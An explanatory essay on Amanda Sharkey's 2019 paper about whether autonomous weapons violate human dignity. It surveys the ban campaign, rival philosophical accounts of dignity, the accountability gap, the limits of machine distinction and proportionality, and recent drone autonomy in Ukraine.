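# Amanda Sharkey on human dignity and autonomous weapons (2019)

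## The paper and the debate it entered

In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey asks whether weapons that choose and attack their own targets violate human dignity, and whether campaigners for a ban should argue on that ground. She concludes that the weapons do violate dignity, but she does not think this is the most compelling reason to ban them and advises campaigners not to rely on it alone.

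Human dignity here means the worth or standing that every person is said to have simply by being human, though its exact meaning is part of the dispute. The paper examines the dignity objection, the claim that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates that worth, however accurate the machine is. It appeared in *Ethics and Information Technology*, online in December 2018 and in print the next year.

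Sharkey took a first degree in psychology and a doctorate in psycholinguistics, then did research in neural computing before joining the computer science department at the University of Sheffield, where she worked on robot ethics. The 2019 paper draws on two of her earlier ones. In *Robots and human dignity* (2014), she considered how care robots would affect older people's dignity, and noticed that writers on the subject used the word "dignity" in contradictory ways. She therefore turned to the capability approach, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's view that a life worthy of human dignity requires a minimum level of each of ten central capabilities, including bodily integrity and control over one's environment. By that measure, a care robot could help or harm a frail person, depending on whether it increased or reduced what that person could do.

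The other paper, *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (2020), came out online in 2017. In it she reviewed attempts to give robots some moral competence and found that the working examples operated only in constrained settings. She wrote that researchers could keep trying or could keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence, and she judged the second option more responsible. Her doubt about moral machines underlies the objection to autonomous weapons that she ends up preferring.

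### Weapons, duties and control

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017), in *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, give the example of the Super aEgis II, a stationary gun built to guard the demilitarized zone between North and South Korea. The gun counts as autonomous only in its unsupervised mode, in which it tracks an intruder and fires or holds fire with no human involved. In its supervised mode, it also tracks the intruder but waits for an operator's command.

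Whether autonomous weapons already exist depends on the definition. Under the American one, some are in service, including Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, and the British Brimstone missile when it searches for armoured vehicles within a set area. In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence set a much stricter standard, requiring an autonomous system to understand "higher level intent and direction", which hardly any existing weapon can do. This allowed British diplomats to tell a UN meeting in 2016 that such weapons "do not, and may never, exist". Sharkey uses the broader definition.

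Two duties under international humanitarian law, the laws of war, come up constantly in this debate. Distinction is the duty to tell combatants from civilians and attack only the combatants. A soldier may fire on an enemy rifleman, but not on a farmer in the next field or on a rifleman who has surrendered. Proportionality is the duty not to launch attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. If the enemy is firing a mortar from beside a school, a commander may have a good estimate of how many children a strike would kill and still have to decide whether silencing the mortar could justify it.

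Meaningful human control is a newer idea. Article 36, a British non-governmental organization (NGO), introduced the phrase in 2013 in a comment on UK policy. It means that a person has enough judgement over each use of force to understand it, decide on it and answer for it. Iron Dome, which fires at rockets, shows why the power to veto may not be enough. Its operators have only a fraction of a second to veto an interception, so Amoroso and Tamburrini treat the system as autonomous in practice. If a gun aimed at people worked the same way, its operator would be in control in name only. By 2014 Human Rights Watch was defining autonomous weapons by the absence of meaningful human intervention, so the demand for control and the demand for a ban partly overlapped. States that liked the phrase still disagreed about what it would require of them.

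### The campaign as of 2018

Seven NGOs founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in New York in October 2012. The following month, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, which the Campaign describes as the first detailed NGO report on autonomous weapons. Two days later, the Pentagon issued the policy directive that contains its definition of them. The Campaign launched publicly in London in April 2013.

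Dignity was not prominent in the debate at first. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' launch statement, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), lists four concerns: robots would lack the judgement that the laws of war require, nobody would clearly be responsible for what they did, rival states would race to build them, and governments that risked fewer of their own soldiers would go to war more readily. The closest it comes to the dignity objection is a remark by Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, that leaving life-or-death decisions to machines "crosses a fundamental moral line".

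The best-known appeal from scientists, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), also makes its case without mentioning dignity. It gives the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet certain criteria, and excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because humans choose their targets. The signatories feared an arms race in weapons so cheap that they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists and dictators. They called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. By Sharkey's count, nearly 4,000 researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics had signed, along with more than 22,000 other people.

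Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology and one of the campaign's spokespeople, made the dignity objection in a 2012 article, and Bonnie Docherty made it again in a 2014 report for Human Rights Watch. The campaign's founding documents had not relied exclusively on dignity, so Sharkey's warning against doing so makes more sense as advice about how much to rely on the argument than as a description of what the campaign had done.

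Diplomats had meanwhile been discussing the weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. Informal meetings of experts began in 2014, and in December 2016 the member states set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. Its first session, planned for August 2017, was cancelled for lack of money. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over the weapons' critical functions. But at their annual meeting in November 2018, the member states agreed only to continue discussions, with no clear objective or timetable for a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch (2019).

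Sharkey puts the number of states backing a ban at 26. That matches the April 2018 edition of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots*, which lists states from Pakistan, in May 2013, to China, Colombia and Djibouti, on 13 April 2018. El Salvador and Morocco joined on 22 November, bringing the total to 28 before her paper appeared. The coalition had also grown, from the more than 72 organizations in 31 countries that Sharkey reports to 87 in 49, according to Wareham's *Statement on the Way Forward* (2018), delivered for the campaign that November.

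At its launch, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots named five countries with high-tech militaries that were moving toward full combat autonomy: the United States, China, Israel, Russia and the United Kingdom. None of the five backed the ban that the campaign wanted. In November 2018, the campaign listed four of them among the dozen or so states that did not support a new treaty. The fifth, China, wanted to ban the use of the weapons but not their development or production.

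Sharkey supported a ban on autonomous weapons and was close to the campaign for one. She thanks Docherty and Noel Sharkey in her acknowledgements for comments on an earlier version, though this does not mean that they agreed with her. Docherty's 2014 report is one source of the claim that the paper examines. Noel Sharkey, a Sheffield roboticist, chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control when the campaign began, and both he and Docherty spoke for the campaign at its launch. Sharkey's criticism therefore differs from that of Adam Saxton, who questioned the dignity argument in 2016 but also argued that no ban was needed.

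### Three kinds of objection

Sharkey sorts the arguments against autonomous weapons into three categories. The first is about whether present or near-future systems can follow the laws of war. The second is that a decision to kill needs human judgement and meaningful human control, even if a machine could match a soldier's record. The dignity objection belongs in this category. The third is about whether the weapons would make war more likely and the world less stable.

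She adapts this from Amoroso and Tamburrini, who use only two categories. Deontological arguments hold that an act is wrong in itself, while consequentialist arguments judge an act or a weapon by its results. Amoroso and Tamburrini classify as deontological the claims that autonomous weapons cannot comply with the law on lethal force, leave nobody accountable, and violate human dignity. They classify arguments about peace and security as consequentialist.

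Those who call legal non-compliance a deontological matter reason that the law places duties on particular people and gives rights to others. The label may seem odd, since whether a sensor can tell a soldier from a shepherd looks like an engineering question. But commanders have a duty to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, and a commander who hands that task to a machine incapable of it has failed in the duty, even if nobody dies as a result.

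Amoroso and Tamburrini also use the two-way division to argue for a legal framework that covers more than lethal weapons. It would include, for instance, swarms of drones that attack uninhabited infrastructure and could destabilize a region without killing anyone. They propose a "confluence model", in which duties and rights take priority wherever they apply and consequences decide the remaining cases. This model would prohibit autonomy in lethal weapons, limit it in weapons that threaten stability, and permit it in some defensive systems that destroy only objects.

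Sharkey takes legal compliance out of the deontological group and gives it its own category. She says she does this to focus more on what weapons and artificial intelligence can do, and on how people differ from machines. The separation is useful because different evidence bears on the two kinds of argument. Better target recognition would weaken the argument that machines cannot obey the law, but not the argument that a machine should not decide to kill. Asaro and Christof Heyns, who reported to the UN on unlawful killings, both hold that the weapons would be unacceptable even if they eventually obeyed the law. Sharkey questions whether they ever will, since in her view compliance would require a moral agent with empathy for humans and a real understanding of their social behaviour.

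The boundary is less clear than the numbering suggests, though, because Sharkey also holds that proportionality requires "informed and considered human judgement". If the law by its nature requires human judgement, no machine could comply with it, however capable, and the question becomes conceptual rather than technical. Much depends on whether "human" describes the quality of the judgement or who makes it.

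### The accountability gap

The accountability gap is the possibility that an autonomous weapon does something amounting to a war crime and no individual is legally responsible. The machine cannot be responsible because it is not a moral agent, so only the many people involved with it could be.

Amoroso and Tamburrini illustrate the difficulty with an invented case. Tests show that an autonomous drone fails to recognize certain civilian buildings 5 percent of the time. The manufacturer, eager for a government sale, falsifies the rate to 0.5 percent. The defence secretary passes the drone on without mentioning any failure rate, but urges great caution near civilian objects. A commander interprets this warning loosely and sends the drone over a sparsely populated area, where it bombs a hospital. Everyone in the chain behaved badly, including the programmer who released the software, yet Amoroso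 and Tamburrini think it would be unfair to charge any one of them with a war crime.

The hospital case is weaker than it looks as an argument against autonomy in particular, because an ordinary guided bomb with a falsified test report could spread the blame in much the same way. Amoroso and Tamburrini themselves say that this "many hands" problem is common in software accidents. Their other argument for the gap has more to do with autonomy. A war crime requires a guilty state of mind, such as intent or knowledge. If even the designers cannot explain why a weapon acted as it did, prosecutors may be unable to show that anyone intended or foresaw the result. Blaming the commander for failing to restrain a subordinate does not help much either, because that doctrine requires effective control, and the weapon acts faster than a commander could intervene.

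They accept that some cases would be easy, such as when a person programs a weapon to commit crimes. They also consider whether state responsibility could fill the gap, but reject the idea because state responsibility does not deter and punish in the way that criminal trials of individuals do.

Sharkey describes the accountability problem as Human Rights Watch put it in 2012 and as part of Heyns's argument about the right to life, but she does not place it in any of her three categories. It probably fits best with the need for human judgement, because a person who makes the decision can be held accountable for it.

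### Her four questions

Having set out the wider case, Sharkey organizes her discussion of dignity around four questions:

1. In what ways do autonomous weapons threaten human dignity?
2. Does it help the campaign to say that they do?
3. Do other weapons violate dignity too? If they do, dignity gives less reason to single out autonomous weapons for a ban.
4. How much does the dignity claim matter to the case for a ban? She words this one in two ways, asking at one point whether dignity is the best argument and at another how important it is.

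## Philosophical arguments: whether killing by machine violates dignity

People who say that autonomous weapons violate human dignity disagree about whose dignity is harmed and what harms it, so a good reply to one version of the objection may not answer another.

### Versions of the objection

The most common version of the argument is that a machine cannot understand what it means to kill someone. In her 2014 report, Docherty argued that an inanimate machine could not truly respect a human life or "comprehend the significance of its loss", and that letting it decide when to kill would therefore degrade human dignity. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch made much the same argument in *The growing international movement against killer robots* (2017). On this view, a more accurate weapon would still degrade dignity because it would still lack this understanding.

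Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, argues that the target becomes "an object that has to be destroyed" and cannot appeal to the humanity of an enemy soldier. Those in whose name the machine kills also lose the chance to make a moral decision. A citizen's dignity could therefore suffer because of her own army's weapons, even if she never went near a battlefield. Heyns draws on the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which closely links the rights to life and dignity. *Dignity, Ubuntu, Humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate* reaches a similar conclusion from ubuntu, an African idea of shared humanity, so it is harder to dismiss dignity as a purely Western concern.

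Asaro argues that law and justice need human judgement. Unlike the rules of chess, the rules of war require interpretation. Guidelines from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), for example, allow an attack on a civilian only if her actions are harmful enough, cause the harm directly, and aim to help one side at the other's expense. Someone has to weigh the evidence on each point and consider other explanations. Asaro infers a duty not to hand the decision to kill to an automated process. His conclusion mentions dignity alongside morality, justice and law, but most of his reasoning does not depend on it.

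Ulgen (2020), in *Human Dignity in an Age of Autonomous Weapons*, draws on Immanuel Kant's view that rational beings have a worth beyond any price and that nobody may treat them merely as means. She takes two ideas of dignity from him. If dignity is a status that carries rights and duties, using autonomous weapons denies people's equality, because one side's soldiers escape physical danger while their targets face more of it. If dignity means respectful treatment, replacing human combatants with machines debases the lives the machines take. Sharkey cites an earlier version of the paper, which also mentions the burns that some Hellfire missiles cause and the stress on civilians who live under constant threat. These two points apply equally to human-piloted drones, which already fire Hellfires.

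### What "dignity" means

Sharkey follows several philosophers in separating two senses of dignity. Inviolable dignity belongs to every human being, while other kinds vary with a person's rank or conduct, as when people praise the dignity of Nelson Mandela. The distinction addresses an old puzzle about how concentration camps could rob prisoners of their dignity if everyone has a dignity that nobody can take away.

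Campaigners mean inviolable dignity, but it is unclear how a weapon could damage that. Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025), in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, suggest a charitable reading: victims keep their dignity, but others ignore it and treat them as if they had none. They still think that writers on AI use the word too loosely. The European Union's AI Act uses it six times without defining it. In many arguments, people use "dignity" in place of a more concrete worry, such as discrimination or avoidable harm, and Rueda and colleagues would rather they named that worry.

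The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher had made a similar complaint about the weapons debate. Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, objects to three "inflationary" uses of the word. Some people apply it to the human species instead of to individuals. Others stretch it to cover every immoral act, or use it to express revulsion and close the discussion. In his own account, dignity belongs to individuals and implies a "tentative" list of five rights:

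1. freedom from severe humiliation and public contempt;
2. a minimum of freedom of action and decision;
3. support in severe need;
4. a minimum quality of life and relief of suffering;
5. protection from use merely as a means to other people's ends, that is, without consent and with severe harm or the risk of it.

Birnbacher thinks the most likely victims are civilians, since soldiers know what war involves and may be able to opt out. He accepts that the weapons could cause civilians a dread so intense that it violates their dignity, as torture does, but he doesn't accept that the machine's decision itself demeans anyone. A machine cannot comprehend the value of a life, but he says this is "a matter of indifference" to a victim who would otherwise face a manned bomber.

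Each part of this argument has drawn a reply. Sharkey finds the complaint about the species contentious, because each decision left to a machine might wrong the particular person it kills. Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, points out that the law protects soldiers too, for instance from treachery and needless suffering, so an enemy who is allowed to kill them can still wrong them. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, rejects the dignity objection overall, but doubts that dignity depends on what the victim feels. His example is the film *The Truman Show*, in which Truman does not know that his whole life is a television programme. The programme's producers are humiliating him even though he does not feel humiliated.

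Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, presents the objectors with a dilemma in *Autonomous Weapon Systems: A Threat to Human Dignity?* (2018), a post on an ICRC blog. If dignity is a value that comes from our ability to make our own choices, then every weapon that kills or injures people against their will offends it, not just autonomous ones. If dignity is instead a high rank, once reserved for nobles and now extended to everyone, as the philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues, then death at the hands of a lesser entity might be an affront. But campaigners do not usually mean this, and it has the odd implication that being killed by bacteria might also be an affront. Pop advises people to leave dignity out of the debate until they agree on what it means.

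Pop's value option does not quite cover Heyns's position. Heyns objects both that the weapon ends a person's power to choose and that its use shows a certain attitude toward that person. These objections differ because two killings can do equal damage to the victims' future choices while showing different attitudes toward them.

### Sharkey's capability test

Sharkey accepts most of the existing accounts of how autonomous weapons threaten dignity and adds one based on Nussbaum's capability approach. Other writers had applied this approach to robots, but she knew of no explicit discussion of it in relation to autonomous weapons. She finds that the weapons would harm at least four of Nussbaum's ten capabilities: living a life of normal length, moving freely from place to place, developing emotionally without being damaged by fear and anxiety, and having control over one's environment.

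She also looks for ways the weapons might enhance dignity and finds few. A robot that does not need to protect itself could perhaps wound enemies instead of killing them, a possibility she takes from the philosopher Patrick Lin. Better sensors might spare civilians, but an army could give their data to human commanders without letting the machine decide.

The approach suits the situation of civilians who live for months beneath armed aircraft, because it counts their fear and confinement as well as the deaths. It is much less helpful on autonomy, because the four capabilities concern what happens to victims, not how they are chosen. A long artillery siege would also harm all four. By choosing this account, Sharkey largely decides in advance that autonomous weapons are not unique.

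### One soldier, two missiles

A hypothetical case shows how much the answer depends on which account of dignity is used. A soldier, who is a lawful target, is guarding a fuel depot with no civilians nearby. In one version, an operator on another continent watches him on a screen, decides that he is a combatant, and guides a missile onto him. In the other, a commander launches the same missile to find and attack enemy soldiers within a few square kilometres, and its software selects him. In both versions, he dies instantly, without knowing what hit him.

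On the capability account, the two deaths are equally bad because each cuts the man's life short. The killing itself is also equally bad under Birnbacher's list of rights, because neither version involves public humiliation and both end the man's freedom equally. A difference could arise only beforehand, if soldiers or nearby civilians feared the autonomous missile more because they could not predict it. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* (2024) suggests that precise autonomous weapons might reduce violations of dignity by immediately killing people whom cruder weapons would leave to die slowly.

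The two cases differ most clearly if dignity is understood as rank, because a fellow human kills the soldier in the first and a machine, which has a lower rank, kills him in the second.

The Kantian verdict depends on which part of Kant's ethics one applies. Both missiles destroy the man's power to choose. But if Kant's principle requires respect, the two cases may differ, because the operator could recognize a person on the screen and hold fire, while the software could not. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* (2019) explains the intuition: if it is wrong to treat persons as mere means, it seems wrong to let a mere means decide how to treat them. Still, a tired operator may give the man no more thought than the software does, and in the software version a human commander did decide to launch.

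In *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018), the military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker raises another problem with the dignity objection. He expects armed forces to prefer weapons that can switch between remote and autonomous control. An outsider who examined a depot after a missile strike could not tell which setting the missile had used, so only its users would know whether they had violated the dignity of a soldier killed there. Baker grants that a hidden wrong is still a wrong, as with a peeping Tom who is never caught. His point is a stronger objection to basing enforceable rules on dignity than to the claim that the killing was wrong.

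### Whether other weapons do the same

Sharkey gives three possible answers to her question about other weapons. One is that all war violates dignity, so every lethal weapon does. Another is that wars will happen, but we should condemn any weapon that causes extreme suffering or humiliation, which would include chemical and nuclear weapons as well as autonomous ones. The third is that a machine's decision to kill is a distinct offence, because the machine cannot value the life it takes.

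Sharkey says it is not clear how to answer the question. Yet she concludes that autonomous weapons are "not unique in this respect", mainly because other weapons also cause pain and suffering. This supports the answer that suffering violates dignity, but it does not refute the answer that letting a machine decide whom to kill does. A nerve agent might violate dignity by how it kills, and an autonomous missile by how it selects its victim.

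Sharkey's appeal to other technology is more relevant. Heyns also worries about machines making non-lethal decisions about people, and he treats autonomous weapons as a pivotal test case. If machine decision-making is what violates dignity, the problem extends well beyond war, but that does not show that other weapons violate dignity in the same way.

A weapon does not have to be uniquely bad before states may ban it. They have prohibited chemical weapons, although shells and bullets can also cause a slow and agonizing death. Uniqueness matters for the narrower task of explaining why autonomous weapons should be banned when other weapons are not. Sharkey addresses that task when she advises against relying "too heavily" on dignity in arguments against autonomous weapons "as distinct from" other means of warfare. Her advice is sound for versions of the dignity objection that depend on suffering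 or lost capabilities. Those who object to machine decision itself must instead name what Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, describes as a feature that all and only these weapons have and that always offends dignity.

Sharkey's other reason for caution is that people do not agree on what dignity means. Vagueness alone does not disqualify a term. People can also disagree about when a civilian becomes a lawful target, but the ICRC's guidelines at least give lawyers tests to argue over, and the dignity debate has nothing comparable. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer still want campaigners to put dignity first. They argue in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that better technology is less likely to overcome an objection of principle than the objection that these weapons cannot tell soldiers from civilians.

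### Respect for the enemy

In *Robots and respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow starts from Thomas Nagel's claim that whatever we intentionally do to another person, even in war, must treat that person as a subject. An attacker does this partly by recognizing the features that make someone a combatant and not a civilian. This recognition creates a minimal relationship between attacker and target, even if it ends in a killing. When an autonomous weapon selects the target, that relationship seems absent, since "in some fundamental sense" nobody decides whether this person should live or die.

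Sparrow then weakens his own argument. It works best if the robot does the killing, but we might equally see the robot as a tool a commander uses to kill. The commander does not know who will die, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. If an attacker using those weapons can still have a relationship of respect with the people targeted, it is hard to see why one using an autonomous weapon could not. Sparrow adds that the comparison could also make people more uneasy about the older weapons. That seems right about mines, since many states have banned antipersonnel mines, so the objection may not be weaker for applying to them too.

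Sparrow's fallback argument is that respect depends partly on convention. What counts as mutilating a corpse varies between societies, but violating a society's own standard shows contempt for the dead. Sparrow thinks that most people now regard sending a robot to kill someone as treating that person like vermin, and that this is enough to justify a treaty. He admits that this case is weaker than many critics of the weapons would like. Conventions can change as people get used to a technology, and we often set them aside to save lives.

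Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves answered him in the same journal, in an article also called *Robots and Respect* (2016). They call the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones "illusory". They also argue that using autonomous weapons would be consistent with respect if an army could permissibly send soldiers but expected the weapons to kill fewer civilians.

The claim about accepted weapons is convincing for cruise missiles but less so for the remotely guided missile at the depot, because its operator chose that particular man. The argument about civilians does not settle what an army owes the soldiers it attacks. Sparrow made a similar point in his rejoinder, calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves because they fail to acknowledge their targets' humanity. His critics replied that other weapons described as evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, cause gratuitous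 suffering, and autonomous weapons need not.

Jenkins and Purves later defended part of Sparrow's conclusion in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020), written with Skerker. They argue that soldiers on both sides are parties to an implicit contract. Each gives up the right not to be a direct target, but only for attacks by agents who can reason morally and understand the value of life. A machine with no projects of its own and no sense of mortality cannot take on a soldier's duties, so a soldier cannot transfer to it his permission to kill. A commander who sends the machine anyway breaks the contract and disrespects the enemy.

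This argument gives the claim of a separate wrong some of the content it lacks in Sharkey's paper, because the breach would occur even if the victim felt nothing. But the contract is most plausible for volunteers, and many philosophers reject the idea that both sides in a war have an equal right to kill. Skerker and colleagues say they hope to explain people's aversion to the weapons more than to persuade those philosophers. Sparrow's difficulty also applies, because if the missile is only the commander's tool, the commander has transferred nothing.

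### Mercy, and how much a wrong can weigh

Zając tries to refute each dignity argument or show that it is really an argument of another kind. He assumes that the weapons can obey the laws of war, since otherwise nobody would need to appeal to dignity to condemn them. A process that reliably follows the law cannot be arbitrary, he says, so complaints about arbitrary targeting are doubts about whether the weapons would obey the law. He also thinks human soldiers attack enemies as threats, much as a machine would. And if Docherty's standard required a killer to understand the value of the life he takes, most soldiers who have fought justly would fail it.

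Docherty could answer that the capacity to understand matters, and that those soldiers had it even if they did not use it. Lim responds that an unused capacity is not enough, and that feelings can also make things worse. He cites an American helicopter gunner in Iraq who in July 2007 mistook a journalist's camera for a gun and killed eleven unarmed people.

The only argument that Zając cannot reduce to something else is about mercy, meaning sparing an enemy whom the law permits one to kill. He gives the example of Ulysses Grant, who declined to shell Confederate troops fleeing Richmond and hoped to capture them soon. Over the following week, Grant's men had to fight the same units in some of the war's most desperate combat. Zając infers that mercy from low-ranking soldiers on the just side probably does more harm than good on average, because it moves the risk onto their comrades. His only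 support for this guess is one general's decision.

Zając takes the case of child soldiers more seriously. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier, has described how his unit refused to consider killing a child of about six who was acting as a Taliban spotter, although sparing the child put them in danger. Zając thinks that stricter orders for the machines could cover many such cases, and that an army with no soldiers at risk could be more lenient. He concludes that the argument from mercy is valid but far too weak to justify a ban. There is also reason to doubt that the argument concerns dignity, because nobody has a right to mercy. A war without mercy may be crueller without violating anyone's standing as a person.

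Defenders of the weapons can therefore reply in two ways. The stronger reply is to deny that the weapons disrespect soldiers, which requires rebutting the argument from the soldiers' contract. The weaker reply is to accept the affront but treat it as a pro tanto wrong, meaning one that other considerations can outweigh. Purves, Jenkins and Bradley Strawser viewed their own 2015 objection this way. They compared using the weapons to sending a known sociopath into battle, which seems wrong even if he follows every rule. If the affront is a pro tanto wrong, an army could be justified in using autonomous weapons when they would save enough lives, provided that they did not also cause the unnecessary suffering that the laws of war forbid. Defenders who argue this way need evidence that the weapons would save lives.

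## Technical and strategic evidence: the legal and consequentialist objections

Whether autonomous weapons would save lives depends partly on whether they can obey the laws of war. Sharkey thinks they cannot, and she finds this objection more convincing than any appeal to dignity. She argues that nobody can write rules that always separate civilians from combatants, and that machines do not understand their situation or the intentions of the people around them. For the same reason, they cannot judge proportionality. She also sees no good reason to expect that anyone could program or train a machine to understand what is morally acceptable.

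### Distinction and proportionality

Sharkey takes much of this from Noel Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, who lists three things that robots lack. First, they lack adequate sensing. A camera may detect a person but reveal little else, and British teenagers defeated surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets. Second, they lack a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could turn into code, since the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense and the 1977 protocol defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Third, they lack an understanding of the situation, whereas a soldier might realize that insurgents are burying their dead or that someone has forced a child to carry a rifle.

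Noel Sharkey divides proportionality into an "easy" problem and a "hard" one. The easy problem is choosing and aiming a munition to minimize collateral damage, and the US military already had software for this. If one bomb would kill all 200 children at a school near the target, the software might find another that would kill only 50. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack near the school at all. Better blast calculations cannot settle this, and he wants accountable human commanders to decide.

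Even a very accurate detector can fail at distinction when combatants are rare. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 people in a town are combatants, and that a detector finds 99% of combatants and wrongly flags 1% of civilians. It will flag 99 combatants and 99 of the 9,900 civilians, so half the people it flags are civilians. In general, if *p* is the share of combatants in the population, *s* the share of combatants that the detector finds, and *f* the share of civilians that it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged person is a combatant is

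*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

For this town, that is 0.0099 / (0.0099 + 0.0099), or one half. The detector would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000 to flag only one civilian for every 99 combatants.

A second check with the same error rates would clear all but about one of the 99 civilians if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. But if one detector mistakes a farmer's hoe for a rifle, the next probably will too. Knowing that it is planting season might clear the farmer, but Sharkey says machines lack this kind of understanding.

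The same arithmetic applies to soldiers, and the result depends heavily on the place. If 9,900 of the 10,000 people were combatants, the same detector would flag 9,801 of them and just one civilian. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* uses this kind of dependence on context to argue against any blanket verdict. A rifle that works in a forest may jam in a desert, and a trained marine will use it more effectively than a novice. Likewise, an autonomous weapon might be acceptable for clearing an enemy trench but unacceptable in a town. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog about international law, similarly argues that a commander can assess proportionality before launching the weapon, so the weapon need not do so. That works for a short attack on a known position, but it becomes less plausible the longer the weapon searches, because civilians may arrive after the assessment.

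### Whether the objection will expire

Rosert and Sauer agree that present machines cannot apply the principle of distinction, but in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* they advise against making this the main argument for a ban. Campaigners won bans on antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions by showing that these weapons killed indiscriminately. But software, unlike a mine, might get better at recognizing civilians, and the argument could then stop applying. It could also lead to restrictions, such as confining the weapons to the high seas, rather than a ban. Finally, it seems to imply that machines may kill combatants as long as they spare civilians, which Rosert and Sauer reject because combatants have dignity too.

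Sharkey's claim about moral understanding answers the worry that objections to autonomous weapons will expire as the technology improves. Better cameras can fix failures caused by poor cameras, but no upgrade will help if applying the law takes a moral sense that machines cannot have. In *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, Sharkey suggests that this moral sense has a biological basis. She cites Churchland's view that human morality grew out of how mammals bond with and care for their kin. A robot has no living body, so it feels no pain and does not care even about itself. Sharkey asks how it could reflect on the harm it had done without feeling guilt or regret.

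The philosopher John Danaher (2019) reconstructs Sharkey's reasoning in four steps: moral agency requires emotions such as empathy, shame and resentment; those emotions require a living biological substrate; robots cannot have one; therefore robots cannot be moral agents. He considers the point about biology somewhat of a distraction, since the argument depends mostly on the claim about emotions.

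Even if every step of the argument is right, a defender of the weapons can reply that a machine need not be a moral agent if it acts as one would. Kahn sets roughly this standard in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, where a weapon passes if it behaves as a responsible combatant would. Sharkey therefore also needs to claim that nothing without moral feelings could reliably match a good soldier's decisions, including in unforeseen situations. Evidence can count against that prediction. She could say instead that a decision made without moral feeling is not a judgement at all, however good the outcome. Better machines would not refute this version, but it would no longer be an objection about what machines can do.

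Her claim is also less useful for answering the complaint about combatants. On a warship with no civilians nearby, there is no civilian harm to weigh, and distinction mostly means recognizing people who are wounded or surrendering. That still demands a lot of a machine, but it is a much narrower task than telling insurgents from farmers.

Kahn goes further, arguing that dignity could be a reason to use the weapons. He grants that primitive ones may violate dignity by attacking civilians, then imagines three cases with much better ones. In each, an officer fighting a just war needs to capture a position. In Case 1, the only soldiers available would probably attack civilians and the machines would not, so dignity permits the officer to send the machines. In Case 2, capturing the position would also prevent large-scale assaults on civilians' dignity, so dignity requires sending them. In Case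 3, a company of soldiers who would probably obey the law is also available, but the machines are even less likely to target civilians. Kahn thinks the officer must still use the machines, unless there is some other reason not to.

Kahn reaches the same conclusion about Case 1 even if the machines express contempt for enemy soldiers. He holds that needlessly endangering civilians violates what he calls basic dignity, which is more urgent than the kind violated by contempt for a combatant. He admits that he asserts this ranking "rather dogmatically", and anyone who thinks soldiers have an equally strong claim to respect will reject it. His cases also leave out Sharkey's option of giving the sensor data to a human commander, which might protect civilians just as well. His argument is strongest where involving a person would make the attack less accurate, or where no communication link is available,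 as often happens in Ukraine because of radio jamming.

### Target recognition in Ukraine

Sharkey was describing the machines of 2018, and some of what she and Noel Sharkey said about them is out of date. In 2012, Noel Sharkey thought that robots might gain limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years, but it took little more than ten. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, reports in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that software on drones recognizes targets in combat from an average of 1 km away, up from 300 metres, and from as far as 2 km in the best conditions.

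Most of this software helps a drone reach a target that a person has already chosen. The drone locks on and steers itself for the last stretch, so it can still hit if jamming cuts off the pilot. According to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, which cites the CSIS research, this raises hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, so units need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These gains are large, but hitting a target the pilot selected is a different skill from selecting the right target.

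In 2025, few drones had even this much autonomy. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine ordered in 2024, only about 10,000 definitely used AI guidance. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, the Institute for the Study of War found that drones with machine vision still could not distinguish targets independently. The Decoder's 2026 article repeats CSIS's finding that no system on the Ukrainian battlefield finds, selects and attacks targets on its own. However, a drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press (*Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*) that both sides had the capability but did not use it widely. He expected more use within 18 months.

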